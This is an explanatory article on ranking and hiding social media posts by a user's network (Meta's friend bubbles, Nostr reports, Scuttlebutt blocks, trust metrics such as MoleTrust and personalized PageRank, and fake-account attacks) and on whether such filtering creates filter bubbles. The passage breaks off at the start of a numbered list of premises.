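# Ranking and hiding posts by what a user's social network does, and whether this creates filter bubbles

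## What network-based filtering is, and what counts as a filter bubble

Every social media platform holds far more posts than one person can read, so it needs rules for ranking and hiding posts in each person's feed. Some rules rely on the person's own contacts. Posts move up when friends like or share them, and move down or disappear when friends report or block them. Supporters often propose such rules as a way to take decisions about visibility away from companies. Critics reply that friends tend to think alike, so a feed based on friends' reactions will enclose each person in a "filter bubble" of familiar opinions.

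### Signals from the social graph

The social graph is the record of who has befriended, followed, trusted or blocked whom on a platform. Network-weighted visibility is any rule that shows, ranks or hides a post for a user according to what that user's connections did with it. Two people can see different things on a platform with such a rule only because they have different connections.

A user's connections supply two kinds of signal. Engagement (likes, shares, replies, clicks and viewing time) usually promotes a post. Flags, which users place on posts or accounts they find objectionable, and blocks can be used to hide one. Both signals can mislead, because angry replies also count as engagement and a flag may be unfair.

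Facebook promotes posts this way in Reels, its short-video feed. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes a feature that looks for videos a user's friends have liked or reacted to and ranks them partly by how close the company estimates each friendship to be. It also attaches a bubble that the viewer can tap to start a conversation with the friend. Nostr, an open protocol on which many independent apps display the same posts, provides an example of hiding. Its *NIP-56*, an optional standard for reports, suggests that an app could blur an account's photos once three or more of the user's friends have reported the account for nudity. The standard describes the definition of "objectionable" as "obviously subjective" and lets each app decide whether to act on a report.

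Promoting some posts also hides others, though less visibly. A person who reads for twenty minutes sees a limited number of posts, so each post that friends promote displaces another, even if nobody objected to it.

Most people's feeds today instead use central curation, in which the platform ranks and removes posts by its own rules and models. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes James Boasberg, the US judge who ruled on an antitrust case against Meta in November 2025. Boasberg wrote that people who opened Facebook or Instagram a decade ago saw updates from friends, and that now they are more likely to scroll through "AI-recommended content". According to SpaceDaily, the court found that Americans spend 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on friends' content.

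The simplest alternative is a following feed, which is limited to accounts the user follows and usually shows the newest posts first. One example is the home timeline on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. It uses the social graph to select posts but does not rank them by anyone's reactions.

These categories overlap in practice. Mastodon's timeline includes posts that followed accounts have shared, which is a mild form of network-weighted visibility. Friend Bubbles uses signals from friends, but Meta decides how much weight each signal gets, so a company can keep considerable control over a feed that seems to be put together by the user's friends.

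### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

Before personal filters became a worry, the technologist Nicholas Negroponte wrote about them hopefully in *Being Digital* (1995). He imagined software that would read every newspaper and newswire and compose a personal summary, a paper "printed in an edition of one", which he called the "Daily Me". *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) quotes his description.

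The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the same image as a warning in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that a democracy needs unplanned encounters and shared experiences, and that a perfectly personalized newspaper would provide neither. His claim was more limited than people often assume. In an exchange of letters with Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Sunstein called the Daily Me a thought experiment and denied having suggested that most people were narrowing their horizons online.

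By 2007 Sunstein was also arguing, in an essay that the University of Chicago Law School carries as *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, that readers no longer have to build a Daily Me themselves, since others can do it by finding out what "people like you" tend to like. Sunstein's evidence of harm was a 2005 experiment in Colorado. About 60 people, in liberal groups from Boulder and conservative groups from Colorado Springs, discussed civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes. In almost every case they held more extreme positions afterwards, even in anonymous statements, and disagreement within the groups shrank. Sunstein's explanation was that like-minded groups hear a lopsided set of arguments, their members want to be well regarded, and agreement makes tentative people confident. But researchers had sorted the participants into groups beforehand,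 and the experiment didn't involve a ranking system. Sunstein also credited like-minded groups with helping to fuel the antislavery and civil-rights movements.

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" and popularized it in a 2011 book of that name. The book opens with two of Pariser's friends, both educated, white, left-leaning women in the northeastern United States, who searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got investment information and the other got news. Pariser concluded that personalization creates "a unique universe of information for each of us". The anecdote shows that two people got different results, but not that either saw a narrower range of information, because two feeds can have nothing in common and both be broad.

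Pariser later shifted his concern from search engines to social networks. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, quotes a 2015 remark that Facebook's algorithm would tend to amplify news "that your political compadres favor", an early argument against network-weighted visibility. Bruns doubts that the algorithm could do this, because most people's contacts are politically mixed and it would have no way to tell which of them are allies. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a ranking system does not have to identify anybody's politics. If a user reacts more warmly to friends who share their views, a model that predicts warm reactions will favor those friends without using any political label.

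### What the terms mean

Pariser never clearly defined the term. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, find at least four concerns in his book: people indoctrinating themselves with their own ideas, the loss of chance discoveries, stronger confirmation bias, and a media diet of sex, power and gossip. Researchers testing the thesis had to pick one. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies and found that some looked for the bubble in what a system shows, some in what users click and consume, and some in what users come to prefer. Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, had already attributed the field's contradictory results to the ambiguity of the original thesis.

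Thorburn's *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* proposes dropping these terms and studying how three things affect one another: what people engage with, what a system shows them and what they think. This is a sensible way to organize research, but people will keep using the term "filter bubble", and it can have a testable meaning if it refers only to what people are shown. A filter bubble is then a narrowing of what a person sees that is caused by a filter, measured against what the person would have seen without it. Changed opinions may result from a filter bubble but are not part of the definition.

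Homophily is the tendency of connected people to resemble each other, here mainly in political views. It is a property of the network and exists whether or not any system ranks posts. Selective exposure is a habit of individuals, which Impiccichè and Viviani (2024) describe in *Comparing Echo Chamber Detection Metrics* as the inclination to seek information that reinforces existing beliefs. A person can seek out sources they agree with and still encounter opposing ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues distinguish selective exposure from selective avoidance, which means actively avoiding uncomfortable material, and they find much weaker evidence for avoidance.

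The same paper distinguishes self-selected personalization, where people choose what they get, from pre-selected personalization, where a website or other actor chooses for them, often without their knowledge. Network-weighted visibility fits neither description well. Users choose their contacts, but someone who befriends a colleague hasn't asked for that colleague's judgment on the news. The contacts react to posts for their own reasons, and software turns those reactions into a ranking.

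Bruns instead proposes that an echo chamber forms when people preferentially connect with each other to the exclusion of outsiders, and a filter bubble forms when they preferentially communicate with each other. These definitions are easy to apply to network data, but they don't mention filtering, so they can't help determine whether a ranking rule is responsible for a filter bubble.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

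In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that gives inadequate coverage because it leaves out relevant sources, even if nobody intends it to. Nguyen gives the example of a person whose contacts are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics interested in opera, ballet and avant-garde art. This person could still miss the news that the country is sliding into fascism. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble in which technology leaves out the sources. Moving to a neighborhood of like-minded people also produces an epistemic bubble, without any technology.

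Nguyen argues that people choose their contacts as friends but then use them as a news service, and that friends make "poor information networks." Another danger is false corroboration. If a person chooses friends because they all believe in the Paleo diet, their agreement is weak evidence that the diet works, because they were selected for that belief. Similarly, an on-screen bubble showing that several friends liked a video is weak evidence that its opinions are right, at least when the friendships are based on those opinions.

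Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large disparity in trust between members and outsiders by discrediting outsiders and inflating members' credentials. Members must agree with a core set of beliefs, some of which support that disparity. They may hear opposing views every day, but they have learned to see the people who hold them as dishonest or malicious.

Many echo chambers contain what Nguyen calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. A leader tells followers in advance that outsiders will deny the truth and call the group a cult. When outsiders do so, followers dismiss the denial because they expected it, and they trust the leader more for having predicted it. Echo chambers therefore need a different remedy from epistemic bubbles. Hearing the missing arguments can free someone from an epistemic bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber.

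The distinction is conceptual, and Nguyen allows that one community can both omit outside views and discredit them. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) turns it into practical tests: why dissenting opinions are absent, how people regard outside sources, and what happens when they meet counterevidence. Records of what a feed displayed can help with the first test but are nearly useless for the other two. For a similar reason, Nguyen faults researchers who found that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers do not exist, since such data are evidence only against bubbles.

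### Narrower than what?

A filter bubble exists only relative to what the person would have seen without the filter, and that baseline can be defined in at least four ways.

One baseline is everything the user's friends posted. Comparing the feed with this baseline isolates the effect of ranking and hiding, because the friends are the same in both. However, no one reads everything their friends post, and the comparison cannot show whether the user's choice of friends is itself narrow.

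A newest-first feed is closer to something a person might read. It also keeps the friends constant and limits the reader to the number of posts that fit into a session. But it is biased toward people who post often and people who post shortly before the reader opens the app.

Someone thinking of switching to network-weighted visibility would naturally compare it with the platform's default feed, since that is what they would give up. But the default feed is also a filter, and it changes whenever the company changes its models. Compared with the default, a network-weighted feed could therefore go from narrowing what the person sees to broadening it, even if the network-weighted feed and the person's friends stayed the same.

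The last candidate is a balanced sample of the opinions in circulation. Using it requires a judgment about what people ought to see, because balance could mean equal shares for two parties, shares in proportion to votes, or some allowance for quality. That judgment is harder in countries with ten parties. A gap between a feed and a balanced sample may also have nothing to do with the filter, since it includes the effect of whom the user chose to follow.

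Claims about exposure often omit the baseline. Meta writes that friend bubbles help people come across more varied subjects and video makers than they would "organically", but it doesn't describe the organic feed or give a figure. More varied subjects and video makers also don't necessarily bring more varied viewpoints, since a user can discover pottery, trail running and a new comedian without meeting an opposing argument. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite an estimate that personalization changes 11 percent of Google search results, and remark that nobody can tell whether this is a lot because there is no benchmark.

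### How researchers measure exposure

The most common measure of a filter bubble is the share of cross-cutting content, meaning political posts that lean toward the side opposite the user's. A researcher classifies each political post or its source as left or right, then divides the number of opposing posts by the total number of political posts in the feed.

Whether a feed counts as a filter bubble depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. For example, an invented left-leaning user, Ana, saw 40 political posts in her network-weighted feed last week, of which 6 (15 percent) leaned right.

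| Baseline | Right-leaning posts | Share | Ana's feed, at 15%, is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything her friends posted | 40 of 200 | 20% | narrower |
| Newest-first feed | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | narrower |
| Platform's default feed | 4 of 40 | 10% | broader |
| Balanced sample, half and half | 20 of 40 | 50% | much narrower |

A critic can correctly report that the filter cut the share of opposing posts by a quarter compared with what Ana's friends posted, and a defender can correctly report that it raised the share by half compared with the default feed. Shares can also mislead when the filter changes how much Ana reads. If the network-weighted feed is so absorbing that she reads 80 posts instead of the 40 she would have read in a newest-first feed, her reading becomes more one-sided, with the opposing share falling from 22.5 to 15 percent, even though she sees 12 opposing posts instead of 9.

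Audience segregation is a measure for whole populations. To calculate it, a researcher finds the conservative share of each post's viewers, averages that share over everything conservatives saw, and subtracts the same average for liberals. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives each see one of two posts. The first post reaches 80 liberals and 20 conservatives, and the second reaches 20 liberals and 80 conservatives. The average is 0.68 for conservatives and 0.32 for liberals, so segregation is 0.36. It would be 0 if both groups saw the same mix of posts, and 1 if no post reached both. To separate the filter's effect from users' own choices, a researcher has to compute segregation for the same people under two different feeds.

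Assortativity of ties measures homophily in the graph. With two camps, it is (*w* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *w* is the share of ties that stay within a camp and *e* is the share that would do so if people connected at random. If the camps are equal in size, *e* is 50 percent, so when 80 percent of ties stay within a camp, assortativity is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The numerator, 0.3 here, is called modularity, and researchers sometimes use it to measure polarization. Impiccichè and Viviani report work showing that this is a mistake, because networks without any antagonism can also be highly modular. For example, cyclists may mostly know other cyclists, and choristers other choristers, without any hostility between the two groups.

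Assortativity describes the social graph before any ranking rule is applied. High assortativity makes it plausible that friends' signals will favor one side, but it does not show that they did in any particular feed.

### Four cases

Suppose that several of a user's friends flag a fake investment offer, and the system hides it. On Nguyen's account, this is not a filter bubble, because a bubble leaves out *relevant* sources, and a good filter improves a person's view by keeping unreliable ones away. Without that qualification, the definition would cover any filter that removes something the user would have seen, including every spam filter. The share of cross-cutting content also handles this case well enough, because a scam has no political side and removing it does not change the share.

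Now suppose the friends flag a cousin's civil argument for lower immigration, and the system hides it. The post was relevant and the user would have seen it in a newest-first feed, so this is a small filter bubble by almost any definition. It is not yet an echo chamber, because the user has learned nothing about the cousin's honesty. A label reading "hidden because three of your friends reported this" would bring it closer to one, because it would discredit the cousin. The software may be unable to distinguish the immigration post from the scam. The report types in Nostr's standard include spam and impersonation alongside "profanity, hateful speech, etc.", and one of its sample reports flags a note as illegal with the comment "He's insulting the king!"

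The case is harder when a user has never followed anyone who disagrees with them. Their friends posted no opposing views for a ranking rule to hide, so the filter removes nothing when the baseline is everything the friends posted. The user is still in an epistemic bubble. The cause is selective exposure if the user picked accounts for their opinions, and homophily if the user just followed friends and colleagues. Bruns would not call this a dysfunction without more evidence, because such a person may well get other news elsewhere and because communities of shared interest do a lot of good. The filter does reduce exposure to opposing views if the baseline is a default feed that adds posts from strangers. If one in ten posts in that feed leans the other way, switching to a feed that relies on friends takes the user's share of opposing posts from 10 percent to zero. Anyone who proposes replacing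 central curation with network-based filtering has to answer for that drop, because it results from the reliance on the social graph that they propose.

Finally, consider a user whose friends constantly share the other side's most foolish and vicious posts in order to mock them. Cross-cutting content might make up half of this feed, more than in most of the others discussed here, and every measure of exposure would rate it as open. Yet the user learns from the friends' scorn how far to trust each post's author, and each new post confirms what the friends said about those people, much as in Nguyen's disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. If the user comes to dismiss the other side on sight, the result is an echo chamber despite the high exposure. Exposure measures also miss the absence of the other side's better arguments, which never reach the user. To detect both problems, a researcher would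 have to record who shared each post and with what comment, and compare the posts that got through with a fair sample of what the other side was writing that week.

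## How systems rank and hide posts through the social graph

The simplest systems count what a user's direct contacts did. More complex ones pass trust along chains of contacts, so a stranger's judgment can affect a user's feed because a friend of a friend trusts that stranger. The choice between them determines how easily fake accounts can interfere and whether newcomers can reach an audience.

### Ranking by friends' engagement

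Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) announced friend bubbles for Reels and the main feed. The following March, Meta published a technical account of how the feature chooses friends and videos.

The system first estimates how close the viewer is to each friend, using two machine-learning models. Facebook trains one by asking randomly selected users whether they feel close to a particular friend in real life. The model learns to predict their answers from information such as mutual friends, past interactions and the locations users provide. Meta runs it every week over trillions of connections. The other model learns from what viewers do when a bubble appears, such as liking the video or commenting on it. The two models can give different estimates for the same friend, since a viewer may feel close to someone whose taste in videos they don't share.

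Next, the recommendation system retrieves a limited pool of candidate videos, since it cannot score every video for every viewer. Meta adds videos that the viewer's close friends have reacted to, because many of these videos would otherwise never reach the ranking stage.

Even then, friends' videos sometimes ranked poorly, because the ranking models had no information about how close the viewer and the friend were. Engineers gave the models that information and trained them to predict how viewers respond to videos with bubbles. They also added a term to the ranking formula, P(video engagement | bubble impression), the probability that a viewer will engage with a video after seeing a friend's bubble on it. Adjustable weights balance this term against the formula's other goals.

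Those weights can change which post ranks higher. In a simplified example, a video's score is its general appeal to the viewer plus a weight times the new probability. A cooking video that no friend has interacted with scores 0.50 on appeal alone. A football video that a close friend loved has an appeal of 0.42 and a probability of 0.3. With a weight of 0.2, the football video scores 0.48 and ranks below the cooking video. With a weight of 0.4, it scores 0.54 and ranks above it, even though the friend's behavior is the same. Meta's account doesn't include the real weights.

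Only friends above what Meta calls a conservative threshold of closeness can appear in a bubble, so the likes of distant acquaintances don't show. This matters for filter bubbles if acquaintances' views differ more from the viewer's than close friends' views do. The system also trains on viewers' responses. If Ana watches videos Ben likes and skips videos Cem likes, the system will learn to show her more of the videos Ben likes, and she will have fewer chances to change her mind about the ones Cem likes.

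Meta reports that people who see friend bubbles spend more time watching, mostly in longer sessions. It also reports that friends' love or laughter reactions lead to more comments and private shares than plain likes do. Meta doesn't say whether it compared people who saw bubbles with similar users who didn't. Sociable users have more friends and so see more bubbles, which could explain part of the difference.

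Facebook's main feed uses friends less visibly. According to Meta, the software gathers recent posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, and scores their relevance by combining predictions from more than 100 models. It then mixes in recommended posts from strangers. The inputs include how often the user interacts with each friend's content. One model predicts how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it, so a post can rise because it is likely to start a conversation among friends. Another predicts whether the user will hide the post, but this prediction does not depend on friends' flags.

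### Trust that spreads through the graph

Most people's friends are too few to judge everything that might interest them. A trust metric, a rule for turning statements of trust into scores, can also use judgments from people further away in the network. A global trust metric gives each person one score for all viewers, while a local trust metric gives each person a separate score for each viewer, based on the people that viewer trusts.

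Personalized PageRank is a widely used local metric. It is a variant of PageRank, which Google devised to rank web pages by the links between them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank Computation*, define it with this equation:

*π*ₛ = (1 − *α*) *P* *π*ₛ + *α* *e*ₛ

Here *π*ₛ is the list of everyone's scores from the point of view of user *s*. *P* is a table of the probabilities of moving from each account to the accounts it follows, and *e*ₛ is a list with a 1 for user *s* and a 0 for everyone else. *α* is the probability of jumping back to user *s*.

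The equation describes a random walk by an imaginary reader, who starts at Ana's account, picks at random someone she follows, moves to that person's account, and repeats the process from there. Before each move, there is a chance *α* that the reader jumps back to Ana's account instead. An account's score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run.

Suppose Ana follows Ben and Cem, Ben follows Dov, and Cem and Dov each follow only Ana. With *α* at 0.2, Ana's own account scores 0.47, Ben and Cem score 0.19 each, and Dov scores 0.15. Ana doesn't follow Dov, but a feed that used these scores would give Dov's likes almost as much weight as Ben's or Cem's. An account that can't be reached from Ana by any chain of follows scores zero, even if it has a million followers. The same account might score very highly on ordinary PageRank, which averages these personal scores over every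 possible starting account.

This version of the metric has no place for distrust. If Cem considers Dov a liar, all Cem can do is not follow Dov, which has the same effect as never having heard of Dov. MoleTrust, a local metric that Paolo Massa and Paolo Avesani developed, does use statements of distrust. It works outwards from the viewer:

1. The software finds everyone the viewer has rated, then everyone those people have rated, and so on up to a set number of steps, called the horizon.
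2. It scores people in order of distance and ignores the statements of anyone who scores below 0.6.
3. To score each new person, it takes the remaining statements from people one step closer to the viewer and averages them, weighting each statement by its author's own score.

Suppose Ana trusts Ben 1.0 and Cem 0.8, so that both clear the threshold. Ben trusts Dov, which counts as 1, and Cem distrusts Dov, which counts as 0. Ana's score for Dov is:

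(1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) / (1.0 + 0.8) = 1 / 1.8 = 0.56

That is below 0.6, so the software ignores Dov's judgments when it works out what Ana should see. Yet if 90 of the site's 100 users trusted Dov, a global average would give Dov 0.9. Small differences in Ana's trust ratings can also change the result. If she trusted Cem 0.65 instead of 0.8, Dov would score 0.61 and Dov's judgments would count, though few people could rate their trust in a friend that precisely.

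EigenKarma was an attempt to rank posts on online forums by trust that spreads from user to user, where rank usually depends on total upvotes. Volunteers had a working prototype by early 2023. Each upvote expressed a little trust in the post's author and, through the author, in people the author had upvoted. There was no site-wide score, so the karma shown on a profile depended on who was looking at it. Even a million upvotes would not boost a post for a reader who had no link to the voters.

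A few small communities tried EigenKarma through a website and a bot for Discord, a chat service. Someone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted, a privacy problem that is hard to avoid in this kind of system. The developers expected to make participation voluntary and probably to leave out negative votes. Development has since nearly stopped. A handful of volunteers managed to build the system, but it never ran at anywhere near the scale of a social media platform.

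Nostr apps regularly use local trust metrics. OpenSats' *Web of Trust* lists Amethyst, Damus and Coracle among the apps that filter posts by an account's position in the follow graph, and describes Vertex, a service that computes personalized PageRank for other apps. Coracle uses a simpler rule. According to Hillebrand's *Trust Without Ceremonies*, it counts how many of the people a user follows also follow a given account, and lowers the score for each person the user follows who has muted it. If 12 of the people Ana follows also follow an account and 3 have muted it, the account would score 9, assuming each mute subtracts one point.

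Hillebrand, who favors Nostr's approach, argues that it succeeds because users never have to think about trust. An earlier system for encrypted email relied on people meeting to sign one another's digital keys, which few did, whereas people follow and mute accounts anyway. But a follow is ambiguous evidence of trust, because people also follow competitors, relatives and politicians they despise. Hillebrand also concedes that the computation mostly runs on centralized services. A user who relies on Vertex no longer depends on a company's judgment about posts but still needs an outside operator to do the calculations, though users can run some of these tools themselves.

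### The Epinions experiment

In *Trust Metrics on Controversial Users* (2007), Massa and Avesani tested global and local metrics on data from Epinions, a consumer-review website where users could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. The data covered about 132,000 users and 841,000 statements, roughly 85 percent of which expressed trust.

To study what happens when people disagree about someone, they defined a user's level of controversy as the number of people who disagreed with the majority about that user. A reviewer whom 60 people trusted and 25 distrusted had a level of 25. Because 25 dissenters are a larger share of 85 raters than of 1,000, they also subtracted distrust statements from trust statements and divided the result by the total. This second measure is 0.41 for the same reviewer, 1 for a user everyone trusts, and 0 for a user who splits opinion evenly. More than a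 fifth of rated users had at least one dissenter, and about 1,200 had ten or more.

To test a metric, the researchers hid one statement at a time, predicted it from the rest of the data, and compared the prediction with what the user had said. Any global metric is bound to do badly on controversial users. For the reviewer with 60 supporters and 25 critics, a single verdict of "trusted" is wrong for all 25 critics, and "distrusted" is wrong for all 60 supporters. A local metric can produce a different verdict for each group, and MoleTrust made smaller errors than the global average on controversial users. It improved little on the global average for the large majority of users, about whom nearly everyone agreed.

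The drawback was lower coverage, the share of hidden statements for which a metric could make any prediction. A global average can score anyone at least one other person has rated. MoleTrust can score someone only if a chain of sufficiently trusted people leads to them within the horizon, and little-known users are the most likely to have no such chain. A longer horizon reaches more people but relies on the opinions of people the viewer knows less about.

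The experiment is good evidence that local metrics predict a user's own judgments better when opinion is divided, but it does not show that those judgments are right. If a user distrusts an honest reviewer out of prejudice, a metric that predicts the distrust counts as accurate. Accurate predictions could therefore please users while narrowing what they see. Massa and Avesani describe the choice between global and local metrics as one between a tyranny of the majority and echo chambers. Epinions users were judging reviews of consumer products, which gave them less reason to divide along political lines.

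### Flags, blocks and labels

Under Nostr's NIP-56, a report is a message that other users' apps can read. It identifies an account, and sometimes a particular post, and assigns one of seven types, such as nudity, malware, spam or "other".

The standard's suggested rule, which blurs an account's photos after three friends report it for nudity, would wrongly blur far more accounts for people with many friends. If each friend has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a particular account, someone with 20 friends can expect 0.1 mistaken reports, so there will almost never be three. Someone with 2,000 friends can expect ten, which is enough to blur almost any account. Using a share of friends instead of a fixed number would help, but most of the 2,000 friends will never have looked at the account, and an app can't distinguish them from friends who looked and found nothing wrong.

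On Scuttlebutt, a peer-to-peer network, users' own devices store posts and pass them on. A device copies posts from people its owner follows, and often from people those contacts follow. According to *ssb friends*, the documentation for the code that decides whom to copy, a friend's block stops the copying unless another friend follows the blocked account. The code assigns 1 to a follow and −1 to a block, adds the steps along a path, and prefers the positive number in a tie. The owner's own block overrides a friend's follow.

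This makes Scuttlebutt more protective of disputed accounts than a rule that counts flags. Such a rule might hide posts by the cousin who argues civilly for lower immigration after three friends flag them, however many other friends enjoy them. On Scuttlebutt, one friend who follows the cousin is enough to keep his posts available, even if several others have blocked him. But if no friend follows him, a single block can keep his posts off the user's device entirely, whereas a user who is shown a blurred photo can at least see that something is there.

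Users' experiences also don't always match the documented rule. In *Blocking Behaviour in Secure Scuttlebutt and ActivityPub / Mastodon*, Cobleigh found that blocking varied between Scuttlebutt apps and that users were confused about it. One user could still see an account that a contact had blocked, and concluded that a block affects only the person who makes it. However, the account would also have been visible under the documented rule if another contact followed it. Users who can't tell which rule applies will struggle to judge what their network is hiding from them.

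Blocks can also inform people without hiding anything. Patchwork Classic, an early Scuttlebutt app, prompted users to give a reason for blocking someone and displayed it on that person's profile as a warning to everyone nearby in the network. In a discussion with fellow developers andrestaltz and mix, mikey wanted to restore this feature because a community can learn what it values by talking about bad behavior. Another developer, Dominic, replied that public flags had only annoyed one disruptive user. The man turned every thread toward conspiracy theories, but the app offered only a few fixed reasons, so people flagged him for "abuse" and he could complain that this was unfair. Dominic thought a silent mute would probably be better. A silent mute also avoids teaching bystanders to distrust someone, and that distrust is how a filter can start to produce an echo chamber.

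In *TrustNet*, Cobleigh (2020) proposes letting a person who hides an account choose whether to recommend that others hide it too. A personal hide affects only that person. A network hide recommends hiding the account to everyone who trusts them, and those people's software then hides it with a propagated hide, which isn't passed on to anyone else. The system records where each propagated hide came from, so if Ana stops trusting Ben as a moderator, her software can undo everything it hid on his recommendation. TrustNet also keeps trust in different areas separate, so Ana can trust Ben's judgment about moderation without trusting his taste in music.

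Cobleigh describes the result as a dynamic blocklist with many sources. An ordinary shared blocklist has one source, and subscribers block everyone on it. On Scuttlebutt, such a list can be an account that only blocks people. Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, also lets users share moderation lists. *The path towards decentralized moderation* explains that sharing blocks is useful because one troublemaker can disrupt many conversations faster than each participant can block that person. Hyphanet, an anonymous peer-to-peer network, therefore passes blocks openly from user to user. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since one unfair entry on a popular list hides its target from every subscriber.

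Bluesky's labels give users another way to choose their moderators. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) notes that anyone can run or subscribe to a moderation service on Bluesky. These services, called labelers, attach labels such as "spam" to posts and accounts. According to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, subscribers can choose for most labels whether to hide the content, see a warning or ignore the label. A labeler can also define its own labels, for example a "spider" label that covers a post's images but leaves the text readable. Each user can subscribe to up to nine labelers besides Bluesky's own, according to the documentation.

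Subscribing to a labeler is not network-weighted visibility, because the labeler may be a stranger. Bluesky treats a post the same way for two people with the same labelers and settings, even if they have no friends in common. The system also keeps some central curation, since Bluesky's own labeler is on by default for every user, and users can't switch off its strongest labels.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited that default labeler using 10.6 million labels it placed on posts in 2025. The researchers agreed with 83.7 percent of its decisions in a sample of 1,000 labeled posts. But when they read 1,000 random posts, they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the labeler had. The labeler's median delay was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for posts it labeled "rude". The researchers judged the posts themselves,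 and another group might judge them differently, especially for rudeness. Friends' flags might catch rude posts that the labeler misses or labels late, but different groups of friends are likely to disagree about what is rude.

Bluesky's *Progress Update* (2025) announced a test of private "dislikes" that would mainly affect the user's own feed but also, to some extent, what others in the same "social neighborhood" see. The company was also developing a way to rank replies higher when they come from people close to the reader's neighborhood. Blocks on Bluesky are public, and Bluesky says that people who visit the profile of someone who has blocked them will see the block, but a person who loses readers because of private dislikes would have no comparable way to find out.

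### Fake accounts

A fake account takes almost no effort to create, so any system that counts accounts gives people a reason to make more of them. Researchers call the use of fake accounts to manipulate a system a Sybil attack. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, worked out the best attack on each of several trust metrics and simulated how much damage each attack could do.

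A global average is easy to inflate. If one of ten real raters trusts a spammer, the spammer scores 0.1. After 90 fake accounts declare their trust, the score is 91/100, or 0.91. Global PageRank is also vulnerable because its random reader restarts at an account chosen from the whole site, so each fake account raises the chance that the reader restarts somewhere the attacker controls. The fakes then send the reader to the attacker. Liu and colleagues found such attacks especially powerful against global metrics based on random walks, and the plain average was harder to manipulate than PageRank.

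Personalized PageRank prevents this because the reader always restarts at the viewer's own account. But an attacker whom the reader can reach can still keep the reader from leaving. Suppose Dov, from the earlier example, stops following Ana and follows only a fake account, which follows Dov back. The reader then moves back and forth between the two accounts until the next restart.

| Account | Ana's scores before | Ana's scores after |
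|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Cem | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Dov | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Dov's fake account | none | 0.21 |

Dov now outranks both of Ana's friends. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker needs only one fake account to manipulate personalized PageRank. They propose instead scoring the probability that the reader reaches Dov at least once before restarting. Further visits add nothing, so Dov scores 0.47 both before and after the attack. They prove that fake accounts cannot raise an attacker's score under this rule, although attackers can still lower other people's scores by withdrawing their own trust.

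Local metrics still depend on how carefully real people choose their contacts. OpenSats correctly points out that a spammer with ten thousand purchased followers cannot reach a user whose contacts have vouched for none of them, but one careless contact can let fake accounts in. Under MoleTrust, suppose Ana's contact Ben trusts a fraudster, who trusts 50 fake accounts, which all trust the fraudster's online shop. With a horizon of four steps, Ana's software accepts all 50 and gives the shop a perfect score. If Cem, another of Ana's direct contacts, had rated the shop, the fakes could not have outvoted him, because MoleTrust would have used only the statements of her direct contacts.

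Some designs limit the damage from such mistakes. On Scuttlebutt, when one of a user's friends blocks an account and another follows it, the user's device copies that account's posts but not those of its contacts, to stop swarms of fake accounts. Pyramid, a Nostr server, admits people only by invitation and holds members responsible for those they invite, so its administrator can remove a member and everyone who joined through them at once.

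Hiding a post can take far fewer fake accounts than promoting one. Under NIP-56's suggested rule, an attacker needs only three accounts among a user's friends to blur someone's photos, and three real friends with a grudge could do the same. Servers have no friends whose reports they could single out, and Nostr's standard advises them not to act on reports automatically because people can game them so easily. Fake accounts can also send reports to a Bluesky labeler, but a report hides nothing unless the labeler acts on it, so sending many false reports mainly wastes the moderators' time.

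Friend bubbles are harder to infiltrate because a fake account would have to become a Facebook friend of the viewer and then pass the closeness threshold. But Facebook's main feed also uses the total likes and comments a post has received from all users, and an attacker can inflate those totals without befriending anyone.

### Newcomers

A local trust metric cannot tell a newcomer from a fake account, because neither has a link from anyone the viewer trusts. Suppose Eve joins the network in the example and follows Ana. Eve still scores zero on Ana's personalized PageRank, because a person's score depends on who follows them, not whom they follow. If Cem then follows Eve as well as Ana, Eve's score rises to 0.07. Until someone like Cem follows her, her posts get no boost in a feed ranked by these scores, and an app that filters out low scores will hide them. Hillebrand acknowledges this "cold-start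 problem" on Nostr.

A system can't rank posts by friends' reactions for new readers who have no contacts. Meta's plans for friend bubbles include better recommendations for people with few friends.

Filling either gap requires a judgment from outside the person's own network. Nostr.Band, a search service, starts its calculation by giving some trust to accounts with a verified identity. Pyramid relies on existing members to invite new ones, and Facebook adds posts from strangers, selected by its own models. Some people need this help more than others. A celebrity who joins will have followers within hours, whereas someone who joins because nobody they know shares their views may post for months before anyone vouches for them.

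## The argument that network filters create bubbles, with a worked example

Newcomers are not the only people whom network-weighted visibility can leave out. Critics argue that it also keeps out established users whose opinions differ from those of the reader's friends. Their argument has five premises:

1. People connect mostly with people like themselves.
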